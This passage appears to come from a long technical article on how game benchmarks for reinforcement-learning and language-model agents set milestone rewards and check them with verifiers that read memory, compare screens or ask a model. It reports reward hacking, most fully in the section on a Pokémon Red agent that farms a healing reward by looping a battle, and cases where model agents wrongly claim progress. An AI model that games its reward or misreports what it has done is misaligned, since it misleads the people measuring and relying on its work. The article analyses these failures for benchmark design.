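The flat values come from PyPI's *Minecraft Diamond Env*, the page for the software package with DreamerV3's version of the task. This version also subtracts 0.01 for each health point lost and adds 0.01 for each one regained. According to the page, a return of 11.1 or more proves the agent got every item, including the diamond. The threshold works because an agent that starts at full health can't gain from the health term overall, so its return can't exceed 11 if it gets only 11 items.

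The choice of weights can reverse a comparison between two agents. For example, one agent might make an iron pickaxe in every episode but never find a diamond, while another takes a gamble and either gets all 12 items or dies before getting any. With MineRL's weights, the first agent averages 547 points, and the second needs to succeed in more than 35% of episodes to beat it. With flat weights of one point per item, the first averages 11, and the second needs to succeed in more than 92%. MineRL's weights make sense for finding an agent that gets diamonds, while flat weights favour one that reliably gets most of the way.

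Large weights can also cause numerical trouble, because the learner has to predict rewards of very different sizes. DreamerV3 deals with this by compressing the scale on which it makes its predictions. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* gives the function as

$$\operatorname{symlog}(x) = \operatorname{sign}(x)\ln(|x|+1)$$

This function turns a reward of 1 into about 0.69 and a reward of 1,024 into about 6.93. DreamerV3 converts its predictions back to the original scale, so the diamond remains worth 1,024 times as much as a log. DreamerV3 could therefore probably have learned with MineRL's weights, although a simpler algorithm might have had difficulty.

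### Once or every time

MineRL has a second version of the diamond task, ObtainDiamondDense, which uses the same items and weights but rewards the agent every time it obtains an item. Cobblestone, which players get by digging ordinary stone, is worth 16, so 64 blocks of it earn as much as a diamond. An agent with a wooden pickaxe can keep digging it without ever looking for iron.

MineRL makes the dense version available for practice but evaluates competition agents only on the version with one-time rewards, so an agent can't raise its final score by collecting cobblestone repeatedly. Competitors who rely on the dense rewards for too long could still accidentally train an agent to do this.

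Repeated rewards can work when the task itself is repetitive. In MineRL's Treechop task, the agent starts near trees with an iron axe and gets a reward of 1 for each log, until the episode ends at 64 logs. Chopping wood is the whole task, so the repeated reward can't distract the agent from other goals.

Another MineRL task, NavigateDense, gives a reward of 100 for reaching a marked block, plus small rewards along the way whenever the agent gets closer. It subtracts points when the agent moves away, so the agent can't collect reward by going in circles, as the bicycle did in the previous section. These dense rewards measure progress towards the target, whereas ObtainDiamondDense rewards a second furnace as much as the first, even though the second usually brings the agent no closer to a diamond.

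DreamerV3's task rewards only the first diamond in each episode. The project page *Mastering Diverse Control Tasks through World Models* acknowledges that this leaves the agent no incentive to pick up any more. Walking past a second diamond is therefore sensible under the rules and doesn't show that the agent misunderstands what diamonds are for.

Benchmarks also differ in whether the agent can see its unlock record. Crafter's rules forbid it, so the agent has only a picture of its surroundings and its current inventory. DreamerV3's Minecraft environment gives the agent more information. The project description reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Standardized Minecraft Diamond Environment for Reinforcement Learning* lists two inventory arrays, one called "inventory_max". If this holds the highest count so far for each item, as its name suggests, the agent can tell from any entry above zero that it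 has already had that item.

One PokéAgent team, Hamburg PokéRunners, supplied such a record itself. It gave its network 38 yes-or-no values covering the competition's milestones, as well as places and Pokémon Centers (where the player heals its team) along the route. In the paper by Karten and colleagues, the team says that these values served as a memory and indicated what the agent should aim for next. It says they also reduced forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones.

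### Distance between milestones

The same list of milestones can be easy or hard depending on the controls. In DreamerV3's Minecraft task, crafting planks, sticks or a table takes a single action once the agent has enough wood. The developers also made blocks break faster, because an agent that chooses its actions partly at random has trouble holding a key down for long.

With these controls, the first four milestones require only chopping some wood and choosing three crafting actions. They earn a third of the available points under flat weights, but only 11 of 1,571 points (0.7%) under MineRL's weights. The last milestone takes much longer to reach, since an agent with an iron pickaxe still has to find a diamond underground, but it adds only 1 point under flat weights.

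*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) tested Dreamer 4, the successor to DreamerV3, on a different version of the diamond task, in which the agent had to use a mouse and keyboard and craft through the game's own menus. Episodes lasted 60 minutes instead of 30. Experienced human players take about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions, to get a diamond. An intermediate milestone such as "make planks" takes much more work here than when the environment offers a single action for it.

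The discount factor reduces the value of rewards that are many steps away. At γ = 0.999, a reward loses half its value over about 693 steps, or 35 seconds of Minecraft at 20 steps per second. Doubling a weight therefore offsets only 35 seconds of delay. The 1,024 points for a diamond are worth the same as 1 point now if the diamond is about 6,900 steps away, which is less than six minutes. Even with MineRL's large weights, the diamond's discounted reward may be close to zero at the start of the game, so a learner with this discount factor needs the milestones in between.

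PokéAgent avoids the issue by setting γ to 1, so the return is the number of milestones reached. But the return then no longer depends on speed. Karten and colleagues report a time of 18 minutes for their top human speedrunner and 20 hours and 45 minutes for the slowest run by one of their own language-model agents, but both runs have a return of 15.

The benchmark accounts for speed in its ranking rather than its reward, so an agent trained only on the stated reward would have no incentive to finish quickly. The ranking first compares the percentage of milestones completed, then completion time for agents that finish, with the number of actions as a tie-breaker. The game keeps running while the agent thinks, so a slow decision adds to the completion time even if the agent then presses the right button.

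### Where the ladder stops

Karten and colleagues ended their ladder at the first gym to keep experiments affordable. Even this part of the game takes an agent thousands of steps and millions of reasoning tokens (the word fragments that language models process), while average human players need about an hour and 22 minutes. The researchers say the ladder can be extended to the full game as agents improve.

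"100% completion" in the PokéAgent Challenge is easy to misread. The competition page describes the track as completing a full Pokémon role-playing game, but a team that reached 100% had completed all 15 milestones and beaten only one of the game's eight gym leaders. The full game also has further battles after the eighth gym leader.

Crafter's milestones proved too easy once researchers allowed more training. When Matthews and colleagues trained a standard learning algorithm for a billion steps on their fast copy of Crafter, it reached about 90% of the maximum return in 51 minutes. This was one reason they built Craftax, which has 65 achievements. One of them, who knew the game's rules extremely well and had unlimited time to think before each action, needed roughly five hours of play to complete all 65 in a single run for the first time.

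A disagreement about training budgets lies behind this result. Hafner limited Crafter to 1 million steps because he thought a larger budget would turn the benchmark into a comparison of computing power. Matthews and colleagues object that this limit mainly tests how efficiently an agent learns from limited experience, and leaves too little time for complex behaviour to emerge. They recommend 1 billion steps for Craftax, which they estimate would take a human more than six years of continuous play, but they also offer a 1-million-step version.

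Both positions are reasonable, but they give the milestone ladder different meanings. An achievement that no agent reaches in a million steps may be beyond current methods, or it may only need more training. AIcrowd's *NeurIPS 2021 MineRL Competition* set an intermediate limit of 8 million steps and four days of training on one machine with a graphics processor. The DreamerV3 experiments used 100 million steps.

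Episodes can also be too short for agents to reach the last milestones. A later version of MineRL adds a diamond shovel worth 2,048 points after the diamond. Its episodes last at most 18,000 steps, or 15 minutes at the usual 20 steps per second, while an experienced human takes 20 minutes on average to obtain a diamond. The shovel accounts for more than half of the available points, but many good players wouldn't have time to make it.

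Faldor and colleagues charted thirteen steps that go much further into Minecraft, up to the defeat of the Ender Dragon. The steps were not part of the agents' instructions, so the researchers could choose the events that best explained the run without giving the agents a new target to exploit.

### Who decides

Hafner designed Crafter and its achievements together, so he could add a game mechanic whenever he wanted to test a particular ability. MineRL's designers had to work with an existing game, Minecraft. Its crafting rules determined most of the milestone order, but the designers still had to choose the diamond as the goal and assign weights that the game doesn't set, such as making an iron ingot worth twice as much as iron ore.

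The tiers in Craftax reflect its designers' judgement of difficulty and how their early agents behaved. They help agents that behave similarly, but an agent that handled the dungeons well from the beginning might not have needed the extra incentive. Hafner's score for Crafter avoids such judgements by measuring each achievement's difficulty by how often an agent unlocks it. Craftax uses the reward to compare agents, so the weights affect both what an agent learns and how it ranks.

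The people who choose a benchmark's milestones may also have built the agents they test on it. Hafner, the first author of the DreamerV3 paper, also published the Minecraft environment that gives its milestones equal weights. Those weights didn't necessarily favour DreamerV3, and others can check because the environment is public. *World Models with Hints of Large Language Models for Goal Achieving* (2024) reused the environment and reports the same 12 items at 1 point each, with settings that fully match DreamerV3's.

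The PokéAgent Challenge's organisers chose what its *Frequently Asked Questions* calls "a standardized list of critical game milestones". A common list matters in Pokémon because earlier projects used different games and harnesses, and counted "steps", "actions" and "turns" differently. The organisers used the list only to measure progress, so competitors could train their agents on other subgoals.

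Heatz, the team behind one entry, let a language model choose its milestones. The team explains in the paper by Karten and colleagues that the model divided the route into subgoals and wrote a short program for each one to check whether the agent had reached it. The model then wrote another program to play towards the subgoal. If that failed, it could rewrite either the playing program or the subgoal itself. People therefore don't have to design a detailed sequence of milestones by hand, but the same model sets the task and writes the test for success.

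## How a milestone is verified: engine state, screen images and the agent's own word

A verifier is the software that decides whether an agent has reached a milestone. It can read the game's variables, compare the screen with stored images, or rely on the judgement of a language model, which may be the agent itself. With any of these methods, the verifier can credit a milestone the agent hasn't reached (a false positive) or miss one it has (a false negative).

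### The procedure

For a one-time ladder, the procedure fits into a few lines of pseudocode:

```
load the starting state
record = empty set
before = read_state()

repeat until the episode ends:
    carry out the agent's action
    after = read_state()
    reward = 0
    for each milestone m:
        if m is not in record and condition(m, before, after):
            reward = reward + weight(m)
            add m to record
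    before = after
```

When the agent in the stone game collects its first log, the wood count is 0 in `before` and 1 in `after`. The software adds 1 point to the reward and puts "collect wood" in the record. If the condition were "the wood count is at least 1" and the code didn't update the record, the agent would earn a point on every step while it held a log.

That condition checks the current amount of wood, while "the wood count rose from 0 to 1" checks for a change in it. The two usually give the same result when the player starts with nothing, but they can differ when the episode starts from a save file where the player already has wood.

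| What happens between two readings | Wood count | "At least 1" | "Rose from 0 to 1" | "Rose" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent collects its first log | 0 → 1 | pays | pays | pays |
| The save file holds a log and the agent does nothing | 1 → 1 | pays wrongly | doesn't pay | doesn't pay |
| The save file holds a log and the agent collects another | 1 → 2 | has already paid | misses it | pays |
| The agent collects a log and uses it up at once | 0 → 0 | misses it | misses it | misses it |

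The test in the last column looks best, but an agent could still pass it without chopping if the game lets players drop things. If the agent dropped its log and picked it up again, the count would fall to 0 and rise to 1.

Save files are common in these benchmarks because they let a designer test one part of a long game. In *PokeRL*, Mudireddy and Patibandla (2026) trained agents on three exercises from the opening of Pokémon Red: leaving the house, reaching the tall grass, and winning the first battle against the player's rival. Each exercise has its own save file, and the third starts at the beginning of the battle, when the player already owns a Pokémon. If a milestone for getting a first Pokémon required only a party count of at least 1, the agent would earn it on the first step of this exercise, whatever button it pressed.

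A test for change needs a correct starting value. If a programmer sets `before` to zero instead of reading it after the save file loads, the software records a rise from 0 to 1 that never happened.

Unlike a change test, a level test can still detect a badge at the next reading if the software misses the moment when the player wins it. For things that players keep, a designer can first record every milestone that the save file already satisfies and then use a level test, so that the agent earns credit only for new progress.

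### Variables inside the game

Crafter's environment keeps a count for each achievement, alongside inventory counts, the player's coordinates and a map of what each cell contains. Inventory counts alone wouldn't be enough to verify every achievement, because waking up, drinking water and defeating a zombie leave no item, and placing a table reduces the wood count.

The verifier has to check whether an action succeeded, not just whether the agent attempted it. In Hafner's Crafter, each tool has its own crafting action, and that action does nothing if the player lacks the materials. A verifier that checked only which action the agent chose could credit the agent with making an iron pickaxe on the first step.

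The author of a game can put a counter wherever an event takes place in the code. Researchers who use an existing commercial game usually can't, but if they run an old console game in an emulator, a program that imitates the console, they can read the console's memory. Mudireddy and Patibandla publish the addresses in Pokémon Red that their environment reads, written as hexadecimal numbers:

| Value | Address |
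|---|---|
| Player's vertical position | 0xD361 |
| Player's horizontal position | 0xD362 |
| Map number | 0xD35E |
| Number of Pokémon in the party | 0xD163 |
| Battle state | 0xD057 |
| Pokémon's health points (HP) | 0xD16C |

Some milestones can be read directly from one of these values. The first exercise ends when the map number changes to an outdoor map, which means the agent has left the house. Others take some interpretation. In the rival battle, a programmer could infer a win if the battle state shows that the fight is over and the player's Pokémon still has HP. In a battle against a wild Pokémon, the same test would also count running away as a win.

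Even a check on a single byte can give wrong results. *PokéAI* (Liu, Sui and colleagues, 2025), a design for a team of language-model agents that play Pokémon Red, uses the same battle address. Its software treats a change in the byte's rightmost bit from 0 to 1 as the start of a battle. If the game wrote 1 there for a wild Pokémon and 2 for an opposing trainer (01 and 10 in binary), the software would detect every wild battle but miss every trainer battle. Tests that covered only wild battles would not reveal the error.

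Many role-playing games also keep event flags, single bits that the game switches on when something happens in the story so that the same scene doesn't play twice. A flag suits a milestone such as beating a gym leader because it stays on afterwards. The save file also preserves it, so the verifier needs to check its value at the start of the episode.

Memory addresses are specific to a game and often to one version of it. *GameBoyWorlds* (Ashok, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built on old handheld games, reports that many Game Boy games, especially fan-made modifications of official ones, have no public documentation of their memory layout.

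The right variable is even harder to find in a modern 3D game. *Mastering PokeGym* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built on Pokémon Legends: Z-A, a commercial game set in a city. Its 114 tasks involve navigation, interaction and finding a target. Each starts from a prepared save file and ends when the agent succeeds or reaches its step limit, which is at most 360.

PokeGym's evaluator scans for signature patterns that identify the state relevant to a task. The researchers plan to release scripts that discover these patterns, and they expect the method to work across game versions, emulators and operating systems. Searching for a pattern avoids dependence on a fixed memory address, but the same pattern might occur in two places, or a game update might remove it.

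Errors in this evaluator would affect how agents develop as well as how they rank. PokeGym's researchers use it in a system that repeatedly revises an agent's instructions, image processing and available actions. They score each attempt as

$$\text{score} = 0.5\,v + 0.5\,[\,0.5\,r + 0.5\,(1-I)\,]$$

where v is 1 for success and 0 for failure, I is the normalised rate of moves that get the agent nowhere, and r measures how often it recovers from such a move on the next step. A false success adds 0.5 to the score, as much as going from the worst possible movement to the best. The system could then keep a useless set of instructions because the evaluator made a mistake.

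### Matching the whole screen

Reading the screen avoids the need to understand the game's memory. *VideoGameBench* (Zhang, Griffiths and colleagues, 2025) tested vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, on ten games from the 1990s. The researchers took images of checkpoints, such as the end of a level, from YouTube walkthroughs. Their software compares these images with every frame the emulator produces while the agent plays.

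The comparison uses perceptual hashing, which reduces an image to a short string of bits in such a way that similar images get similar strings. The distance between two strings is the number of positions at which they differ, known as the Hamming distance. By default, the software counts a checkpoint as reached if this distance is below 12. For Kirby's Dream Land, a platform game, the researchers chose stricter thresholds of between 6 and 8. (People who compete to finish games quickly use similar software to time their runs.)

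If each hash has 64 bits, a common length, two random strings differ in 32 places on average, and in fewer than 12 about once in 20 million comparisons. Chance matches between unrelated images are therefore a smaller problem than game screens that look alike. In the puzzle game The Incredible Machine, the only sign that a player has completed a level is a tiny textbook that appears on the screen. A hash of the whole screen may hardly change when it appears, so the software could register an unfinished puzzle as finished.

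The method can also miss a real success if Kirby's health bar differs from the one in the walkthrough, or if the video and the emulator's picture differ in resolution or aspect ratio. The researchers say that manual tuning can solve these problems. But a threshold loose enough to allow for a different health bar will also accept more wrong screens, and the best compromise may differ between checkpoints.

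The paper's data allow a small accuracy check. Because so many runs scored 0%, the researchers also reviewed them by hand and estimated how far each had got, to show that the low scores weren't just a result of widely spaced checkpoints. Both sets of scores are available for 49 runs, covering the seven public games and seven models. The published score includes credit for the first checkpoint in the three runs where the hand estimate is beyond it, and is 0% in the other 46, where the estimate falls short.

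This agreement is some evidence that false positives are rare early in a game, but three successes are too few to rule out frequent false negatives. A verifier that missed one checkpoint in three would still catch all three about 30% of the time. No run reached a second checkpoint, so the comparison doesn't test the later images. Errors there could substantially distort the benchmark's percentage score, which depends on the furthest checkpoint reached.

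### Matching a dialogue box

GameBoyWorlds checks whether a task is complete by comparing only a fixed rectangle of the screen with a stored image. Ashok and colleagues prepared 50 short tasks in each of ten games, including Pokémon Red and two Zelda games. For every task, one of the researchers played to the starting point and saved the game, then completed the task and stored an image of the part of the screen that showed success. That part is often a dialogue box, such as the message that the player has obtained an item. The benchmark detects gym badges the same way in its longer challenge, which uses two fan-made Pokémon games.

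During an episode, the software calculates the average absolute difference between the pixels in this rectangle and those in the stored image, and counts a difference of up to 0.01 as a match. Each button press lasts 19 steps of the emulator's clock. The agent sees only the last picture, but the software checks the picture at every step, so it can catch a message that appears and disappears between two of the agent's observations.

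Ashok and colleagues state that false matches are rare because a Game Boy draws the same event with the same pixels each time and the threshold requires a near-exact match. This argument is plausible, but it doesn't measure the error rate.

The threshold is less strict for a larger rectangle, because the difference is averaged over more pixels. A dialogue box that fills the bottom third of the 160 × 144 screen has 7,680 pixels. If brightness runs from 0 for black to 1 for white, up to 76 of them could change from black to white or back before the average difference passed 0.01. Replacing one digit with another might change only about 20. A message about buying two antidotes could therefore match the stored message about buying one, unless the designer chose a smaller rectangle around the number.

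The researchers replayed each task to confirm that the match occurred at the moment of success and not before. This shows that the task is possible and that the check works for one route, but an agent that succeeds by another route could end up with a different message and produce a false negative. Several checks also depend on the style of the text box, so every save file uses the same display settings. An agent that changed the style in the options menu could make its own success undetectable.

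The method works only for events that produce a distinct screen every time they happen, and changing the threshold can't fix this. Ashok and colleagues left out tasks that don't meet this condition, such as changing a variable that the game never displays, or reaching an outcome that appears only if the player later opens a particular menu. They acknowledge that this biases the benchmark towards events with immediate visual feedback. GameBoyWorlds therefore has few tasks that could show whether an agent is bad at slow, invisible preparation.

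### Asking a model

A language model can judge events that are hard to describe in code or capture in a picture. Liu and colleagues designed a "Critique Agent" to do this. It receives the task, the resulting state of the game and a summary of what the playing agent did, and orders another attempt if it finds the task incomplete. In their example, the task is to move from position (1, 5) to (6, 10), and the critic checks where the player is. Two lines of code could do this without error, so the example doesn't show why the job needs a language model. Liu and colleagues had built only the part of the system that plays battles when they published, so there is no measure of the critic's accuracy.

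An agent that judges its own progress can believe it has reached a milestone when it hasn't, or fail to recognize that it has. In VideoGameBench, GPT-4o had to talk to a character in a Zelda game to receive a shield. It stood near him and kept pressing A although no dialogue appeared, and later tried to leave because it wrongly believed they had spoken. In Doom II, Gemini 2.0 Flash cleared the first room but kept shooting until it ran out of ammunition because it thought an enemy was still alive. In Pokémon Crystal, GPT-4o forgot that it already had its first Pokémon.

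Newer models make similar mistakes. Ashok and colleagues ran an agent based on Gemini 3.6 Flash in Pokémon Red, and it got stuck because it kept trying to choose a first Pokémon when it already had one. In the PokéAgent Challenge, Karten and colleagues tested Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, which are command-line agents intended mainly for programming. These agents often made wrong assumptions about their progress and had trouble identifying their place in the sequence of milestones. They could request the game state through a tool, but an agent that knows its current location and party doesn't necessarily know which parts of the story it has completed. Karten and colleagues' findings are qualitative, and they don't report how often an agent claimed a milestone it hadn't reached.

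An experiment in GameBoyWorlds comes closest to measuring the harm from letting a model judge its own success. A model proposed its own practice tasks, attempted them and judged whether it had succeeded. It then repeated the apparent successes from slightly different starting positions and judged those attempts too. The researchers used the attempts that passed to train a new version of the part of the agent that presses the buttons.

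The training lowered the agent's average success rate on the benchmark's tasks, as judged by the environment, from 40.7% to 22.6%. The rate fell from 38.8% to 8.2% in Pokémon Red and from 36% to 4% in Pokémon Crystal.

Ashok and colleagues suspect that the model misjudged its practice attempts, which would have filled the training data with failures. The experiment doesn't isolate this cause. Performance fell further in games the agent hadn't practised on, which the researchers take as a sign that it had become too specialised. A better test would train one agent on attempts the model approved and another on attempts a reliable verifier approved.

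Suppose a model judging its own attempts recognises 90% of its successes but also approves 30% of its failures. If it succeeds in 40 attempts out of 100, it approves 36 successes and 18 failures, so a third of the training examples are wrong. If the task is harder and it succeeds only 10 times, it approves 9 successes and 27 failures, so three quarters are wrong. Self-judgement therefore produces the least reliable training data for the milestones an agent most needs to practise. A second round of judging helps only if the model doesn't repeat the same mistakes.

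At test time, GameBoyWorlds doesn't let the agent decide whether it has completed a task. The agent does judge the smaller steps it plans for itself, because the environment has no check for those. One part of the agent, the executor, presses the buttons and may declare a step complete. Another part, the supervisor, checks this claim against the screen images. After a failed attempt, the supervisor also checks whether the agent has undone an earlier step, for example by closing a menu it needed. Both parts use the same model, so they may misread an image in the same way.

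In Heatz's entry in the PokéAgent Challenge, a language model wrote a short program to test whether each subgoal had been met, instead of judging success itself. The program always gave the same result for the same game state, and people could read it to look for errors. The model could still have written the wrong condition, but it couldn't count a subgoal as met when the condition it had written was false.

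### Comparing the methods

| Evidence | Causes of false positives | Causes of false negatives | Cost | Portability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter in the game's code (Crafter) | Programming errors | Programming errors | Cheap to run, but needs access to the code | One game |
| Fixed memory addresses (PokeRL) | A misunderstood byte, or progress already in the save file | A change that falls between two readings | Cheap to run once someone finds the addresses | Often one version of a game |
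| Signature scan (PokeGym) | The same pattern in the wrong place | A pattern that an update has removed | Needs scripts to find the patterns | Intended to work across versions |
| Whole-screen hash (VideoGameBench) | Screens that look alike | Differences in health bars or video format | Cheap to run, with tuning for some checkpoints | Games with recognisable checkpoint screens and a walkthrough video |
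| Part of the screen (GameBoyWorlds) | Nearly identical messages | Another route to success, or changed display settings | A person has to complete and record every task | Any Game Boy game, with new images for each |
| A model's judgement | Belief in a success that didn't happen | Forgotten or misread progress | One or more model calls for each check | Almost any game |

A model's judgement is the easiest method to transfer to a new game, but it can take a lot of computation, while comparing two numbers in memory takes almost none. When the GameBoyWorlds agent is working on one of its own intermediate steps, each button press takes at least three calls to the model: one to choose the button, one to describe what changed on the screen, and one to judge whether the step is complete.

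False positives do the most damage when a milestone is rare. If p is the true success rate, f the share of failed episodes that the verifier accepts and n the share of successful episodes that it misses, the reported rate is

$$p(1-n) + (1-p)f$$

Suppose an agent finds a diamond in one episode out of 1,000. A verifier that misses 10% of the diamonds lowers the reported rate from 0.1% to 0.09%. A verifier that catches every diamond but counts 1% of the failed episodes as successes raises the reported rate to about 1.1%, eleven times the true value. The same 1% error would hardly matter for a milestone that the agent reaches in half of its episodes. An unexpected first success on a very hard milestone is therefore worth checking by hand.

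Benchmarks could measure these errors by running two verifiers on the same episodes, one that reads memory and one that checks the screen. Pokémon Red and Pokémon Crystal would be good games to start with, because their memory layouts are well documented and GameBoyWorlds already has screen images for 50 tasks in each. A person would need to review only the episodes where the two verifiers disagreed, although this would miss any errors that both made.

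### What the player can see

A verifier may use information that the agent doesn't have. Designers can show the agent none, some or all of this information, and their choice changes which abilities the benchmark tests.

Crafter's agent sees only a picture, but Hafner lets researchers use the environment's exact values for debugging or other kinds of study. VideoGameBench gives agents the raw picture and a description of the goals and controls. Its rules forbid screen overlays and data from the game's memory, and the agent receives no signal when it reaches a checkpoint. PokeGym's agents see four images: the current view ahead, the previous one, and views to the left and right. If an agent fails in one of these benchmarks, it may have planned badly or misread the screen.

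The PokéAgent Challenge reveals part of the game state. Agents receive the screen image and their Pokémon's species, levels, health and status, but no information about puzzles, moving obstacles or available moves. The paper's main text says that agents can't see items as data, but a comparison in the appendix lists the bag among their inputs. Other projects have revealed more. According to Karten and colleagues, when these systems first became popular, Claude Plays Pokémon supplied the player's location and the squares the player could walk on, while the company Nunu AI gave its agent a full description of the map, party, items and characters.

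With that much information, an agent no longer has to recognise a wall in a picture, so the game mainly tests planning and memory. Ashok and colleagues think this explains why language models can finish whole Pokémon games in some projects, while the best model they tested completed only 49.3% of their short tasks. As evidence, they say that hand-made perception tools helped their own agent, built for longer play, carry out actions better. But those tools didn't read the game's memory, and the agent did well only in official Pokémon games, which the model already knew. In the fan-made Pokémon Brown, it never left its starting town. Knowledge of the game may therefore matter as much as access to its state.

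Hidden information can also reach the agent indirectly. PokeRL doesn't pass the memory values directly to the policy, but it uses the player's position to draw a second image that marks where the player has been on the current map. In a comparison over 300,000 training steps for each version, agents with this image covered 41% of the squares in the first town, compared with 12% for agents without it. The image serves as a memory that the agent didn't have to build, so the two versions test different abilities even though the verifier is the same.

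## Controlled experiments on reward design

A controlled experiment on reward design changes one part of the reward, keeps the game and the learning algorithm the same, and compares the resulting agents. In *Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Pleines, Addis and colleagues did this for roughly the first fifth of the game. They removed some rewards, enlarged another, and recorded how far the agents got and how they behaved.

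### The Pokémon Red set-up

The agent starts in Pallet Town after an early errand, with a water-type Pokémon called Squirtle. The study tracks seven milestones: reaching Viridian Forest, defeating the gym leader Brock, reaching the cave Mt. Moon, reaching Cerulean City, defeating its gym leader Misty, completing a quest for the character Bill, and defeating a thief, which completes the city's part of the story.

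At each step the agent presses one of seven buttons. It sees a small greyscale picture of the screen, a map of the nearby squares it has visited, the health and level of its Pokémon, and flags for completed events. An episode lasts 10,240 steps, plus 2,048 for every event the agent completes.

Pleines and colleagues used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a common learning algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. They trained each version five times with different random seeds and tested every run at 25 points during training, with 30 episodes each time. For comparison, they collected 30 playthroughs by skilled human players.

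The reward has four terms:

- **Events:** 2 points for each completed event, such as a trainer battle or a step in the story.
- **Navigation:** 0.005 points for each map coordinate the agent visits for the first time in the episode.
- **Healing:** 2.5 times the fraction of health restored, added up over the agent's Pokémon.
- **Levels:** a reward based on L, the sum of the levels of all the agent's Pokémon:

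$$R_{\text{level}} = 0.5\,\min\left(L,\; 22 + \frac{L-22}{4}\right)$$

Each level is worth 0.5 points until the total reaches 22, and 0.125 after that, to discourage the agent from fighting wild Pokémon endlessly just to gain levels. (Mudireddy and Patibandla write that this study's reward function has more than 25 components, but it has only these four terms.)

An event earns the same reward as 400 new coordinates, or as restoring 80% of one Pokémon's health. The agent can earn the reward for each event or coordinate only once per episode, but can earn the healing reward as often as its Pokémon get hurt.

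### Removing one reward at a time

An ablation removes one component of a system to find out what depends on it. The table shows the ablations for agents that start with Squirtle. Figures after ± are standard deviations, in percentage points for the success rates.

| Version | Milestones out of 7 | Beat Brock | Reached Cerulean City | Beat Misty | Completed Bill's quest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
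| Human players | 7.00 ± 0.0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Without level reward | 4.60 ± 0.7 | 95% ± 0 | 79% ± 10 | 31% ± 30 | 32% ± 40 |
| Baseline, all four rewards | 4.19 ± 0.2 | 99% ± 0 | 85% ± 10 | 27% ± 30 | 11% ± 20 |
| Without healing reward | 3.94 ± 0.2 | 99% ± 0 | 91% ± 10 | 7% ± 10 | 0% |
| Navigation reward × 10 | 1.04 ± 0.1 | 4% ± 10 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Without navigation reward | 0.00 ± 0.0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

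The navigation reward made the biggest difference. Without it, the agents visited about 35 coordinates per episode and never reached a milestone. With ten times the usual reward, they did almost nothing but explore, avoiding battles and menus, which use up steps.

By a rough calculation, the 3,284 coordinates these agents visited were worth about 164 points, at 0.05 points each. Their event count was 16.4, but the starting state probably already included about 13 events, since even the agents that hardly moved had a count of 13.4. The remaining three events were worth about 6 points. The agents had no loop to exploit, because each coordinate earned points only once, but there were so many coordinates that they didn't need one.

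The level reward led the agents to catch more Pokémon. They had 3.5 on average with it and 1.6 without it. Their strongest Pokémon was at about level 27.5 in both versions. Pleines and colleagues suggest that without the level reward the agent could concentrate on events, most of which are trainer battles that raise levels anyway.

The healing reward taught the agents to use Pokémon Centers. Without it, visits fell from about 19 per episode to nearly zero. A player whose Pokémon have all fainted goes back to the last Center visited, or to Pallet Town if there is none, so agents without the reward had to repeat long walks. Those that reached Cerulean City needed about 28,800 steps on average, compared with 25,300 for the baseline.

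The study has no version without the event reward, so it doesn't show how much that reward contributed to the agents' progress. It does show that completing events differs from advancing the story. The baseline agents completed 51.8 events on average, slightly more than the human players' 50.5, but reached only 4.19 of the seven milestones. Getting a potion from a helpful character earns the same 2 points as beating a gym leader. Misty's gym is optional on the way to the next city, and the agents often skipped it. Pleines and colleagues think critical events may need larger rewards, but they didn't test this.

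### What five runs can't show

The agents without the level reward got the furthest, but this doesn't establish that the level reward is harmful. With five runs per version and the standard deviations above, the difference of 0.41 milestones has a standard error of about 0.33, so it could easily have arisen by chance. Pleines and colleagues write that training is unstable and that many of their learning curves would be hard to tell apart if the plots showed standard deviations.

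The average of 4.60 milestones also doesn't match the rest of its row. It should equal the sum of the seven success rates, as the baseline's average does if every episode reached Viridian Forest. For the agents without the level reward, the rates add up to at most 4.31, which would reduce their lead over the baseline to about 0.12.

Another problem is that the study reports each version's best result during training rather than its final one. This favours versions whose results fluctuate more, because the best of 25 noisy measurements is partly luck.

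A study would need about 25 runs of each version to detect a true difference of 0.41 four times out of five at the usual 5% significance threshold, if the standard deviations stayed the same. Each run took about 36 hours to train and about as long to test. The study has enough runs to show that the navigation reward matters, since a drop from 4.19 milestones to 1.04 or zero is far larger than the variation between runs.

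A large standard deviation can also mean that the average combines two very different kinds of run. One version of the agent, which used a recurrent network for memory, beat Brock in 76% of episodes, with a standard deviation of 40 percentage points. Four runs with a 95% success rate and one that always failed would produce roughly these figures.

That version also did unusually well on Bill's quest, which takes three interactions in a fixed order and starts again if the player leaves the house too early. It completed the quest in 48% of episodes, although it reached Cerulean City in only 49%. Agents without a memory but with faster text and no battle animations visited Bill's house in 71% of episodes and finished the quest in 19%. Both versions should have been able to track their progress from the event flags. Memory may have helped the agents use that information, but results again varied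 by about 40 points between runs.

### The healing exploit

Pleines and colleagues repeated the experiment with Bulbasaur, another of the three Pokémon a player can start with. These agents got to Mt. Moon in 94% of episodes and never got out the other side to Cerulean City. They had found a way to earn the healing reward over and over:

1. The agent starts a battle with a wild Zubat, a bat that lives in the cave.
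2. Zubat uses Leech Life, which takes health from Bulbasaur and gives it to Zubat. The agent loses no reward for this.
3. Bulbasaur uses Leech Seed, which drains health from Zubat and restores Bulbasaur's own. The agent earns a healing reward.
4. Both Pokémon keep recovering, so the battle goes on almost indefinitely.
5. Before Bulbasaur faints, the agent goes to a Pokémon Center, earns another healing reward and can start again.

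The Bulbasaur agents healed about 399 times per episode and visited a Pokémon Center 88 times, compared with 23 heals and 13 visits for the human players. If each of the 399 heals restored a tenth of Bulbasaur's health, together they would be worth about 100 points, as much as 50 events.

The exploit works because the agent gains reward when health rises and loses none when it falls. Losing and regaining a tenth of Bulbasaur's health earns 0.25 points but leaves the game much as it was. The bicycle experiment had the same flaw. Subtracting reward for lost health at the same rate, as Crafter's health reward does, would cancel the gain.

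The event reward couldn't sustain such a loop, because beating a trainer completes that event permanently and the agent has to find a different one to earn another 2 points. A one-time reward for the first visit to each Pokémon Center, which the study didn't try, might therefore have kept the useful habit of stopping there without rewarding the agent for getting hurt.

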